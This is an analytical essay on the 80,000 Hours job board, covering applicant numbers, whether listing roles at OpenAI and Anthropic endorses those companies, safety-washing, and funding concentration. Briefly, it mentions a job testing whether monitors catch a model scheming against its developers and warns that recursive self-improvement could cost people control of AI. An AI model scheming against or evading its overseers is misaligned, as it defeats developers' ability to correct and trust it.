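A correlation of 0.5 is slightly high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, with wide variation between settings. Combinations of up to five methods averaged 0.47. A nonprofit that relied on an unstructured interview would gain only about 0.18 from the extra 90 applicants, because it would be bad at telling which of them to hire.

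### Weaker and less suitable applicants

The example assumed that the 90 people who switched were as good as everyone else and equally suited to both jobs, which may not be true of real applicants. Suppose only 30 of them could do the nonprofit's job, and the nonprofit could immediately identify the other 60. It would then have 40 suitable candidates and an expected hire of 1.08, still well above 0.77.

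The outcome is worse if the newcomers are weaker in ways that are hard to see. If they are on average half a standard deviation below the original 10, and the nonprofit hires the person with the highest score, the expected quality of its hire rises only from 0.77 to 0.83. If they are a full standard deviation below, it falls to about 0.50, so the nonprofit would have been better off without them. Scores depend partly on luck, and with 90 weak applicants there is a good chance that one will be lucky enough to outscore a stronger person.

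An employer can limit this damage by giving more weight to candidates' track records and being more suspicious of surprising scores. But the example shows that sending a small employer more applicants may not help it, which is a concern given the reported rise in weak candidates from the 80,000 Hours board.

Nobody knows whether extra applicants are usually weaker. 80,000 Hours thought they might be, if the most suitable people apply first and less suitable ones have to be talked into it. But it also thought the best people might be busy in other jobs and need the most persuading. In its experience, the best candidates often needed strong encouragement.

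### The cost of rejected applications

80,000 Hours generally encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, because being hired is usually worth many times the effort of applying, many people underestimate themselves, the process is partly random, and practice helps. This is good advice for an individual, but the runner-up loses much of what the successful applicant gains. The loss is only partial because the runner-up can do something else useful.

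If each application takes two hours, though, going from 100 applicants to 1,000 adds 1,800 hours of applicants' time, about a working year, and improves the expected hire by 0.37 standard deviations. That could easily be worth it for a director who will stay five years, but it would be hard to justify for a six-month contract.

Employers have little reason to make this comparison because they don't pay applicants for their time. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which employers choose the screening rules that get them the best recruits and ignore the effort applicants put into meeting those rules. In the worst case, this effort cancels out almost all of the benefit applicants get from being hired. The paper constructs this case to show that it is possible, not to estimate what happens in practice.

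Extra applications do take up employers' own time. Someone with 83 hours to read applications can spend about 50 minutes on each of 100, or five minutes on each of 1,000. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applicants have very little time for each one, which may make their choices worse. In the example above, if faster reviewing lowers the correlation between scores and applicant quality from 0.5 to below about 0.39, an employer with 1,000 applicants will, on average, make a worse hire than one that assesses 100 carefully.

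Interviews are a greater burden because they take time from people with other work to do. The firm studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) rejected 95% of applicants before interviewing them, and 90% of its interviews didn't lead to a hire. At those rates, 1,000 applications would lead to 50 interviews and five hires. At an AI safety organisation, the interviewers may be the few senior researchers who supervise everyone else.

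Employers also learn less from applications that are easy to send. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) describes a model in which making it easier to apply can leave both sides worse off. When applying takes a lot of effort, an application shows that someone particularly wants the job. When it takes almost none, people apply everywhere, and the employer can't tell who would accept an offer or who has thought about the work.

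The remaining harm is that good people may give up on the field after a long run of rejections. The evidence for this is mostly personal testimony, some of it from a forum discussion in which applicants questioned what 80,000 Hours had been telling them.

### "We need more people"

On 13 February 2026, in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, the job-seeker Nick (2026) asked why people with excellent credentials struggled to find work if the world urgently needed more of them. Nick had the impression that every new role on the job board attracted hundreds of strong applicants, so the jobs didn't seem neglected even if the problems were. Nick also asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if they had money and plenty of good candidates.

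Barnes, the board's manager, replied that applicants with great credentials often aren't a fit, because many roles need a particular skill set and a lot of background knowledge about EA or AI safety. He also said that an organisation may lack the management capacity to take on more people, and that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to bring them in.

Nick thought the first point described an ordinary market with too many applicants. An employer with 300 good applicants can pick whoever will be productive soonest and doesn't need to train anybody. Technology companies had hired less polished people during the pandemic because they badly needed staff. He also asked why more of the available money wasn't going into managers and training if management capacity was the real shortage.

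Other replies were about advertising. Another forum user, NickLaing, asked whether the field needed more jobs before it tried to attract more people, and whether organisations like 80,000 Hours were honest enough about the job market. Ebenezer Dukakis compared these organisations to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are delicious, people who drove across town for nothing might not come back. Dukakis thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should say how many tacos it had. Larks replied that a queue might make people more eager.

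One commenter, who hoped to change careers and had small children and a demanding job, wrote that there was no point in applying if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges. The commenter accepted that this might be best for the cause, but wanted to be told if that was the case. Ula Zarosa doubted that anyone could tell applicants this without also discouraging the rare people whom employers need.

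Employers outside AI safety also struggle to fill jobs despite having plenty of applicants. *'It feels challenging to break through'* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters in the wider economy say qualified people have become harder to find. Even so, "we need more people" is misleading if it makes a reader expect a job. It would be more accurate to say the field needs more people with certain skills and more managers to supervise the rest.

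Anaeli V. claimed that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them wouldn't be noticeably worse. If selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, cutting a random pool from 1,000 applicants to 100 lowers the top scorer's expected performance by 0.37 standard deviations, which an employer might well notice. With unstructured interviews the drop is about 0.14, which would be hard to spot. The claim is therefore most plausible for employers that select badly. Another commenter suggested closing applications after the first 70 or so, but those applicants wouldn't be a random sample.

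### What employers told MATS and 80,000 Hours

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It describes the results as impressions, mainly about technical work, and it has an interest in how employers see its fellows. The interviews strongly support Barnes on management capacity. Technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, and each senior researcher could mentor only a few before quality suffered, so the organisations looked for people who could work almost alone from the start.

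This partly answers Nick, because employers can be picky even when they badly need staff if they lack the capacity to train people or absorb a hiring mistake. But it also makes Nick's question about investing in managers more relevant, since money for salaries won't help much if nobody has time to supervise. Some larger organisations did have room to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it.

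The interviews also suggest that employers gain less from a large pool of strangers than its size implies. The strongest evidence for a candidate was having worked with someone the employer trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. If an employer trusts only references, 900 more applicants without them will add a lot of reading and few serious candidates. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* guesses that 30% to 50% of paid roles are filled without an open hiring round, for instance through referrals. It agrees with Barnes that experienced newcomers often have the skills but too little background knowledge.

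80,000 Hours' *Survey results* is more encouraging. Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running organisations that work on making AGI go well. Several said that, except in technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to be hired. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience also seemed plenty. Employers found it hardest to hire excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

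That list supports Barnes's point about fit, and it shows why an employer may receive many impressive CVs without finding the right person. It fits less well with the article's conclusion that readers often don't need niche skills, since a Mandarin speaker who knows AI safety well is fairly unusual. The article also doesn't report how many of the 38 gave each answer, or whether they could manage more staff.

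The survey is probably more encouraging than the MATS interviews because MATS asked mostly about technical research, which the survey's most hopeful advice excludes. A policy officer with two years' experience might therefore be right to apply widely, but a machine learning graduate with no references could send dozens of applications to employers that have nobody free to supervise a beginner.

The survey's respondents also urged job-seekers to publish their work and show what they can do. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, was sceptical about the writing part of this advice. He thought applicants should demonstrate success at the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing, though he admitted this is particularly hard for generalists.

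## Does listing a job at an AI company endorse the company?

80,000 Hours says in its FAQ that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation. The editors may think poorly of the employer's other jobs, or even of its mission. But some applicants will assume that a curated board has partly decided for them which employers deserve an application.

80,000 Hours defends this policy by saying that people at a large organisation do very different things, some good and some harmful. It also thinks it would be too hasty to ignore all jobs at governments and big technology companies, since they are the most important players in several of the problems it cares about. A job at a harmful organisation might be worth taking if the work itself does good, the employee could make the organisation less harmful, or the skills would be useful later. But 80,000 Hours thinks it almost never makes sense to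 take a job that directly does a lot of harm. When two options are close, it would prefer the employer that does good overall, since working somewhere harmful can change a person's values or suggest that they support what the employer does.

The distinction between a role and its organisation is easy to accept for a government. Someone who works on pandemic preparedness can do good whatever the government does about farm subsidies. The distinction is harder to accept for a frontier AI company, because its safety staff are trying to reduce a danger that their colleagues may be creating, and they depend on those colleagues for computers, access to models and influence.

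### What readers take a listing to mean

Yonatan Cale, an EA Forum user, had always thought the 80,000 Hours board was a list of high-impact jobs. When he learned that the editors listed some jobs mainly for career capital, he ran a Twitter poll aimed at people interested in effective altruism. He told them about these jobs, said there was no way to tell which they were, and asked whether they had known this and whether it was important. Of the 140 voters, 55% hadn't known and thought it was important. The other answers got about 15% each, so if one of them was "didn't know, not important", about 70% of voters hadn't known.

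The 55% could be off by more than the 8 or so percentage points expected from a random sample of 140, because the voters chose themselves and people who felt misled had more reason to vote. But people who follow effective altruism on Twitter probably know more about 80,000 Hours than someone who arrives from a search engine. The poll also asked about career capital, not about whether a listing endorses the employer. Still, when Cale wrote, a large heading on the board explained that some roles addressed problems directly and others built career capital. If most of the voters missed it, a sentence in the FAQ about organisations is unlikely to reach many readers.

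Cale's moral objection was about harmful employers. The editors might list a job at one because a thoughtful employee could improve the company from inside. Readers won't learn this from the company's own advertisement, so those who take the job may just help the company do what it was already doing. Cale thought it could sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do more good, but not to send other people into one without telling them. He also disliked the private feedback form, because staff could forget a message and nobody else would see it.

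The staff replied that they couldn't say how much they had listed each role for its direct impact and how much for career capital, because every role offered some of both. They promised to mark the organisations they recommended most, let readers filter for them, rewrite the FAQ and the tagline, link each employer to its page on the EA Forum, and put the feedback form on the front page. Cale welcomed this, but pointed out that a forum page gave people no obvious place to say that an employer was harmful.

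In September 2023 he added a note that the changes had mostly resolved his criticism. On 20 August 2026 he added another saying he thought the board was misleading again, but he didn't explain why. That month, the front page of 80,000 Hours described the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", with no mention of career capital beside it. But the board had used that tagline since at least May 2023, so the tagline can't fully explain why he changed his mind. Readers could also still filter out the career development roles, if they noticed the option.

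Barnes, the board's manager, thinks the layout and FAQ let the board include career-capital roles "without too much risk of misunderstanding". He may be right about a job at a think tank, where a misunderstanding does little harm. But a reader who misunderstands a listing at OpenAI could spend years helping to build something that 80,000 Hours considers extremely dangerous.

### IT support at OpenAI

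In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, the forum user whose complaints led the job board to remove two roles, emailed 80,000 Hours about the jobs it listed at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. They included two that don't sound much like safety work: an IT support engineer at OpenAI, who would look after Mac computers and the local network, and a product manager at Anthropic, who would quickly prototype new services.

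Ellen also objected to how the board described the companies. It called Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and gave applicants no warning about either company's past behaviour. Ellen guessed that more than half of the board's readers knew little about that history. Ellen thought even real safety jobs could do harm, because a company could use its safety research to resist stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers.

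Ellen published the email in February 2024, after seeing little change. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the core reason for listing such roles was that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. He was defending advice he had written the year before in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*. The article described these companies as among the best places to gain AI-specific career capital, but warned that some jobs there could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid some of them.

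Hilton and Ellen agreed that an IT engineer helps the company as a whole. Hilton replied that what the engineer learned, and the people they met, could outweigh the harm. Ellen thought the engineer would certainly help the company, but that the later benefit was speculative.

Barnes added that the company descriptions had linked to this advice since June 2023, but the staff had accidentally removed the links a few weeks earlier and hadn't noticed until Ellen complained. They then restored the links. Apparently no readers had reported that the links were gone, which suggests that few were using them.

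### The case for removing OpenAI

The argument grew much larger after several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in spring 2024. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, published on 3 July, Raemon (2024) called on 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. Raemon also opposed listing Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case was less clear.

Most of the evidence was about broken promises and secrecy. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Raemon, it provided far less, and disbanded the team when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left. The company had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that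 Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and other former employees doubted that the company was on course to handle AGI safely.

The secret agreements reflect on OpenAI's character, and they also make it harder to interpret the silence of people who left. Raemon pointed out that an earlier group of safety researchers had left without much public criticism, which had somewhat reassured outsiders. If those researchers had signed agreements not to criticise the company, their silence should have given outsiders very little reassurance.

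Raemon thought someone might do good at OpenAI if they could get on with the leadership without adopting its views, and could tell research that reduces the risk of extinction from research that mainly improves the next product. But that takes a lot of skill and background knowledge, and a job board can't check whether its readers have either. Raemon disagreed with 80,000 Hours' long article about working at AI companies, but didn't object to the organization keeping it, because it at least helped people think about the decision.

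Raemon found the case for information security jobs the hardest to answer, because stopping criminals or foreign governments from stealing models seems useful even at a reckless company. Raemon still preferred to remove these jobs, mainly to put pressure on OpenAI, but admitted to having no decisive argument. Raemon said promises would no longer be enough for the company to regain its place. Altman's departure would have prompted a real reassessment, and public statements from other senior leaders might have helped if they admitted what had gone wrong and held people accountable for it.

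### Barnes's reply

Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise preventing catastrophe. About a month earlier, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, dropping roles with a looser connection to safety. Ellen objected that this description of the old listings was too kind. Hilton's reply from February supports Ellen's objection, since it said the board had listed some jobs for career capital, whether or not they had much to do with safety.

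Barnes defended the remaining roles on their own merits. He argued that even if OpenAI didn't care about extinction at all, it would want to keep competitors from getting its models, which would also be better for the world. He also thought talented people could do important safety research there, even if they had little power and lower priority than the teams improving the models.

The board's "job cards", which briefly describe each employer, already had notes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The note on OpenAI described its teams working on alignment, policy and security, linked to the career article, and added that the company was the subject of news stories about its safety work. Several commenters thought this was far too gentle. A reader who hadn't followed the news could easily have taken the mention of news stories as praise.

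Barnes agreed that the note needed to be more concrete and changed it during the discussion to make clear that the board recommended particular jobs at OpenAI and not necessarily the company's other jobs. One commenter suggested also telling applicants to look closely at each role and judge for themselves whether it would do more good than harm. Another wanted to remove OpenAI's logo and replace its name in search results with "Harmful frontier AI Lab", which another user considered too adversarial.

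### Safety jobs in name only

A company can call almost any job a safety job. Raemon asked Barnes how he would know if OpenAI were "safety-washing", or using the label mainly for appearance. The example was an opening for an Alignment Science researcher, whose duties included running machine learning experiments and finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. Raemon guessed a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job with a token mention of safety, and thought any estimate below 10% would be a stretch.

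A little arithmetic shows how much this disagreement matters. Let *p* be the chance that the job is really capabilities work, *h* the harm it would do in that case, and *g* the good it would do if it is real safety work. Taking the job does more good than harm on average if:

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *h*

At Raemon's 60%, the good would have to be more than 1.5 times as large as the harm, but at 10% it would only have to be about a ninth as large. Somebody who thinks one more capabilities researcher does little damage could therefore accept Raemon's 60% and still list the job, while somebody who thinks the damage is enormous might refuse to list it even at 10%. The applicant also has to compare the job with the best alternative, which might be a job at a safety nonprofit with none of this risk.

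Barnes answered that he increasingly judged roles by team. He was enthusiastic about Alignment Science and about Preparedness, which tracked catastrophic risks from the company's models. He was less sure about Safety Systems because its safety work was more likely to blend into product work, though he definitely wanted people to work on some of the problems it described. He didn't expect the teams' descriptions of themselves to be straightforward lies.

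Barnes said he would turn against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to have less to do with safety.

Raemon thought Barnes was still trusting the company too much, since the promise to the Superalignment team had also been in writing. Raemon also argued that three kinds of team look very similar from outside: one that improves today's models and learns things that help with more powerful ones, one that sincerely believes it is doing this but is wrong, and one that doesn't believe it and uses the word "alignment" for publicity.

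The publication test is the more useful of Barnes's two because outsiders can check it, and good published research helps even if OpenAI never uses it. A commenter in a parallel discussion similarly argued that it is fair to call a job a safety job if most of it is spent developing and publishing techniques meant to prevent catastrophe, however unlikely the employer is to adopt them. But the test is slow, because a new employee could spend a year on a team before the team fails it. It also can't be used for information security, where good work usually stays secret.

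The stated-goal test is weaker because the company writes the goal. A team can drift towards product work without announcing it. The test would catch a company that openly lowered its ambitions, but that isn't what Raemon was worried about.

### The teams since 2024

Two of the three teams still exist. Two OpenAI job advertisements from 2026, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, describe a Preparedness team within Safety Systems. Its work is to measure and predict what frontier models can do, keep safeguards on track to deal with extreme threats, and coordinate the company's efforts. In 2024 its stated task was to identify, track and prepare for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The new description puts more emphasis on allowing OpenAI to keep releasing models safely, but I don't think the goal is clearly weaker, because it still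 covers extreme threats and includes more about preventing them.

Safety Systems is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, another 2026 advertisement, says the group makes sure the company's best models can be safely deployed for the benefit of society. That could cover almost anything from preventing extinction to stopping a chatbot from swearing. The group's Pretraining Safety team aims to build "safer, more capable base models" and to detect unsafe behaviour earlier in training. Earlier detection is plainly safety work, but the same researcher might also make the base model more capable, which Barnes's policy is supposed to exclude.

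It is less clear what happened to Alignment Science. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' list of OpenAI teams that work on safety and governance included Preparedness, Safety Systems, Governance and Security, but not Alignment Science. OpenAI may have renamed the team or moved its work elsewhere. The Recursive Self-Improvement Safety job, for example, includes research on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, which is close to what Alignment Science was for.

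So Preparedness probably passes Barnes's stated-goal test, while Safety Systems remains doubtful. 80,000 Hours hasn't published team-by-team results for either test, so readers can't tell whether its staff still use them.

### One list or two

Another commenter on the 2024 post sympathised with 80,000 Hours because it had explained its policy clearly, but thought people would predictably misunderstand it. The staff do more or less endorse many of the employers on the board, so somebody browsing quickly has good reason to assume that they endorse the rest.

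The commenter proposed splitting the board into two sections, one only for jobs at organisations the staff endorsed and one for any job that might do a lot of good, chosen as jobs are now. The staff could also use more than two grades, including "fully endorsed" and "partially endorsed". If they kept only the broad list, the commenter wanted them to rename it and move it off the 80,000 Hours website.

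The split would also help people know how to behave once they have the job. A new employee can simply help an organisation succeed if it does good, but if it may do harm, they have to keep asking whether helping their manager also helps the world.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, liked the idea of separate sections but thought the real problem was that 80,000 Hours was too polite about employers. He wanted it to recommend whatever jobs it thought best and criticize the employers harshly where necessary. He compared it to a credit-rating agency, which is useless if it can't give a bad rating. In a draft warning, he compared working at OpenAI to joining a big tobacco company to make its products less harmful, and advised against almost every role outside safety and computer security.

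The first commenter was willing to keep the tobacco comparison but wanted more acknowledgement that thoughtful people disagree about AI development. They also worried that very blunt warnings, such as describing a company as hostile territory, could make the company suspicious of anyone who follows 80,000 Hours' advice and lead applicants to hide that they had followed it. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should accept that risk and never encourage people to hide that they had used its advice.

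80,000 Hours didn't split the board. The closest it came was its old filter for highlighted organisations. It now highlights individual roles instead, which fits its policy of endorsing roles but tells readers less about what the editors think of the employer. The organisations page lists frontier companies and safety nonprofits together.

The commenter also suggested settling the matter with a survey. If it found that fewer than 10% of the board's users thought 80,000 Hours was endorsing the organisations, the commenter would be surprised and would view the current design more favourably. Nobody seems to have run the survey, although a single question on the board's front page would probably get more than 140 answers in a day or two.

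### Frontier companies on the board in late 2026

80,000 Hours listed 39 AI safety, policy or security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI in November 2026. Meta and xAI don't have entries on the organisations page, though that page is incomplete.

The board had 16 OpenAI listings in June 2024, around the time the editors were restricting them, and the number has since risen by three-quarters. OpenAI has also grown a great deal, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the editors have relaxed their restrictions. *Careers at OpenAI*, a page on the website of the investor a16z, showed 833 openings in September 2026. If the total was similar in November, the board listed about 3% of them.

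CEA's *Opportunities Board*, where many of the current listings are copied from 80,000 Hours, advertised OpenAI's Recursive Self-Improvement Safety job in 2026. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems making better AI systems, and the job includes testing whether monitoring systems can catch a model that is scheming against its developers. The board also listed a Preparedness job on recursive self-improvement and a research scientist job at Anthropic studying it for $350,000 to $850,000 a year. Another listing was for an engineer at Google DeepMind to build protections against misuse before new models come out.

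All four have a label that says they offer "direct high impact on an important cause". The label is much simpler than the warnings 80,000 Hours gives. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours said on its OpenAI page that it was concerned about the company's record and recommended almost none of its roles. It made an exception for safety and security roles, because OpenAI might build AGI within a decade and such work could then be extremely important. It also invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to ask for career advice.

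By late November, the warning on the Anthropic page was harsher still. 80,000 Hours said that frontier companies were "gambling with our future" by racing towards recursive self-improvement, which could quickly lead to people losing control of AI. It told readers to take a safety role at one of these companies only if they were confident that it would do more for safety than their other options, and had checked their reasoning with someone else. The OpenAI page is from eight months earlier, and the newer warning is about frontier companies in general, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the staff now think worse of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

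These warnings are much closer to what Raemon and Habryka asked for than the 2024 note about news stories was, but they also make it less clear what a listing means. The FAQ still says that 80,000 Hours endorses the role, while the Anthropic page tells readers not to take a safety role there unless they can make the case for it themselves. Together, these make a listing more like "investigate this carefully" than "we recommend this", and I think the board would be clearer if the FAQ said so.

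Readers may also miss the warning. On the organisations page, the three companies have the same one-line description, which mentions their alignment, policy and security teams but not gambling. The criticism is on each company's own page. Other boards that copy a listing may not copy the warning.

### The advice behind the warnings

The Anthropic and OpenAI pages both link to a longer career article, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite it in May 2024 because events since the first version had made its staff more concerned about these companies, according to the EA Forum post sharing the new version (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024). The article's overall recommendation is "it's complicated".

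The article's advice on most jobs is much simpler. 80,000 Hours thinks the great majority of roles at these companies mainly speed up progress towards transformative AI, including sales, fundraising, human resources and operations as well as research on more powerful models. It advises people to avoid these roles unless they trust the company's leadership and structure enough to be enthusiastic about helping it succeed. This is a big change from Hilton's defence of non-safety jobs, although 80,000 Hours still thinks career capital can occasionally justify taking one.

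80,000 Hours favours roles in technical safety research, some kinds of governance, company policies for releasing models safely, and information security. Staff in these jobs can use models and computing power that outsiders can't get, and can talk directly to the people whose decisions they want to change. Even alignment research may speed up AI development, because a model that does what people want is easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this research reduces risk overall, but says that people strongly disagree about which research does.

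The article also warns that colleagues may gradually persuade an employee to worry less about the risks of AI. Owning shares in the company gives the employee a financial reason to agree, and a high salary makes it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends keeping friends and some savings outside the company, watching for changes to the role, and being ready to resign. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other roles instead, so someone who follows the board's advice could still end up in a job that the board would not list.

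80,000 Hours names many alternatives, including GovAI, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, and the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. It says these carry less risk of doing harm and often build good career capital too.

80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote to the article that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This isn't evidence that anyone influenced the listings, and the warning on Anthropic's page is unflattering. But few readers will see the footnote, and they might want to know about the connection when deciding how much to rely on the board's opinion of these companies.

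The article is now milder than the warnings that link to it. It calls working at a frontier company "an important option to consider", whereas the Anthropic page tells readers to assume that a job isn't good enough until they have made a case for it. 80,000 Hours warns in the article that it may go out of date quickly, and its advice on working at frontier companies probably has.

### Readers, replacements and the company's conduct

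Cale's complaint, Ellen's request for warnings and the proposal for two sections all assume that people will make worse decisions if they mistake the board's opinion of a job for its opinion of the company. Better labels would address most of this concern, whatever people think of OpenAI. They wouldn't fully address Raemon's doubt that a few sentences could give a newcomer the judgement the job requires. The current advice to discuss an offer with an adviser is a reasonable response to that doubt only if people follow it.

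Other arguments depend on who would get the job otherwise. In a later discussion, one forum user defended the listings by arguing that companies would fill the roles anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to have them. A critic of the OpenAI listings used similar reasoning to oppose them, arguing that good safety researchers already know about the company, so a listing mostly reassures people who are hesitating.

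I find this argument persuasive about OpenAI's name but less so about its vacancies. A security engineer could know the company well without knowing that it is hiring for a suitable team in London this month. The people the critic was worried about surely exist too, and nobody knows how many people are in each group.

80,000 Hours also rejects the idea that taking a harmful job doesn't matter because someone else would do it. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so a harmful project would probably go a little worse without that person. The same reasoning applies to useful safety work. If the runner-up is nearly as good, taking the job does less good or less harm, but that doesn't make a harmful job helpful.

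The exception is when the reader would do something in the job that the runner-up wouldn't. Ellen said that whistleblowing was the crux: if some safety staff were willing to expose dangerous practices, it might be good overall to have them at these companies. Another user had argued that even staff with little influence could keep records of internal concerns, and might make their colleagues take the risks more seriously just by having lunch with them. *What should you do next?*, a page that accompanies 80,000 Hours' video about OpenAI, says that employees who objected to the company's political activities got it to clarify its position and make commitments. But 80,000 Hours chose that example to encourage people, and it doesn't show how often objections fail.

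Better labels and better applicants can't address the most serious arguments, which are about how the company behaves. If OpenAI doesn't give a safety team the computing power it promised, the team will get less done no matter who joins it or how carefully they read the warning. One forum user argued that nobody has shown that people can ever reliably control AI much smarter than themselves. If they can't, the user said, safety research at these companies mainly gives false reassurance, and 80,000 Hours shouldn't list any of these jobs. Another user replied that there are real proposals for controlling such AI, such as using each generation of trustworthy AI to help check the next. The job board's editors can't settle this disagreement, but they have to take a position on it whenever they approve one of these jobs.

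How much the company's conduct matters depends on the job. It matters least for information security, since a stolen model is dangerous whether or not its owner was responsible. It also matters fairly little for research that the company publishes, because METR or a university can use the results if the company ignores them. Research that stays inside the company is useful only if the leadership acts on it.

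A company's conduct affects the value of its policy jobs more than that of its other jobs. Somebody who writes a responsible company's rules for releasing models could do a great deal of good, but at an irresponsible company the same person might spend their time helping it avoid regulation. 80,000 Hours notes that governance staff at these companies have a conflict of interest, because they help shape the laws that will apply to their employer. Yet its board includes policy among the roles it lists at all three companies, while saying on the OpenAI and Anthropic pages that it is confident only in roles working on safety and security issues. The board may list only policy jobs that it thinks are about safety, but endorsing these roles still comes closest to endorsing the company.

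## Do listing choices favour some research agendas over others?

A research agenda can appear on a job board only if someone advertises paid work on it. Suppose two approaches to AI safety are equally promising, but one has ten well-funded organisations and the other has a dozen people living on small grants. The first could fill a page of the board while the second never appeared, even if the editors favoured neither.

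The jobs that editors choose from therefore already reflect other people's priorities. AI companies decide which safety jobs to pay for, which is one reason so many of their listings are in information security. Governments decide which jobs to fund at their own institutes. Most safety nonprofits rely on philanthropy, and more than half of that money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

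### The largest funder

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Coefficient Giving's share at "likely way over 50%". Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, allow a rough check. They add up to about $554 million for 2025, including $400 million (72%) from Coefficient Giving, and an expected $1.78 billion for 2026, including $1 billion (56%) from Coefficient Giving. The share falls because the digest lists an expected $600 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

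Coefficient Giving's share is lower under a broader definition of safety philanthropy. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which would be 22% to 37% of the total. The $168 million may leave out policy grants, so the true share was probably higher.

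Funding is much more concentrated than the listings. By the digest's figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for funders is about 0.54 for 2025 and 0.38 for 2026, compared with at most 0.07 for the employers on the 80,000 Hours board. Companies and governments don't need this money, but the jobs at thirty nonprofits may reflect the choices of two or three funders.

Within Coefficient Giving, a few people make most of these choices. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post. At $200,000 per employee per year, $10 million would pay 25 people for two years. Two grantmakers' opinion of an agenda can therefore decide whether about 25 jobs exist for the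 board's editors to consider listing.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged blind spots. It was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was still catching up in 2025. Its main funder, Good Ventures, also declines some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit.

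Other funders have different priorities but less money. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches. The digest forecasts that his fund will give about $30 million in 2026, less than 2% of the total. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 argument for splitting up this kind of influence, acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders. Having several funders helps a project that one of them has rejected, but the others are too small to replace Coefficient Giving.

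More money doesn't quickly lead to more listings, however. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, but the 80,000 Hours board went from 105 AI roles a month in 2024 to only about 120 afterwards. Grants often cover several years, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to spend more on computing and higher salaries, neither of which creates a vacancy. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so the effect on listings may show up later.

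Coefficient Giving also pays for the board. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* shows that Coefficient Giving had given over £20 million of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026, or at least 44%. Coefficient Giving recommends the board to people who want to work for the organisations it funds. There is no evidence that it has asked the editors to list or reject anything, but their choices may match its preferences anyway, because both organisations have close ties to effective altruism and think about AI in similar ways. If an agenda has both Coefficient Giving's money and a place on the board, job-seekers therefore have reason not to treat these as two independent recommendations.

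### Research with few vacancies

Independent researchers have no employer, so their work almost never produces a listing. They often live on small grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 across all its projects, not just AI safety, for a total of about $6 million, or an average of about $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants, averaging about $1.8 million. A grant that size can pay for several advertised jobs, while $26,000 might support one person for a few months.

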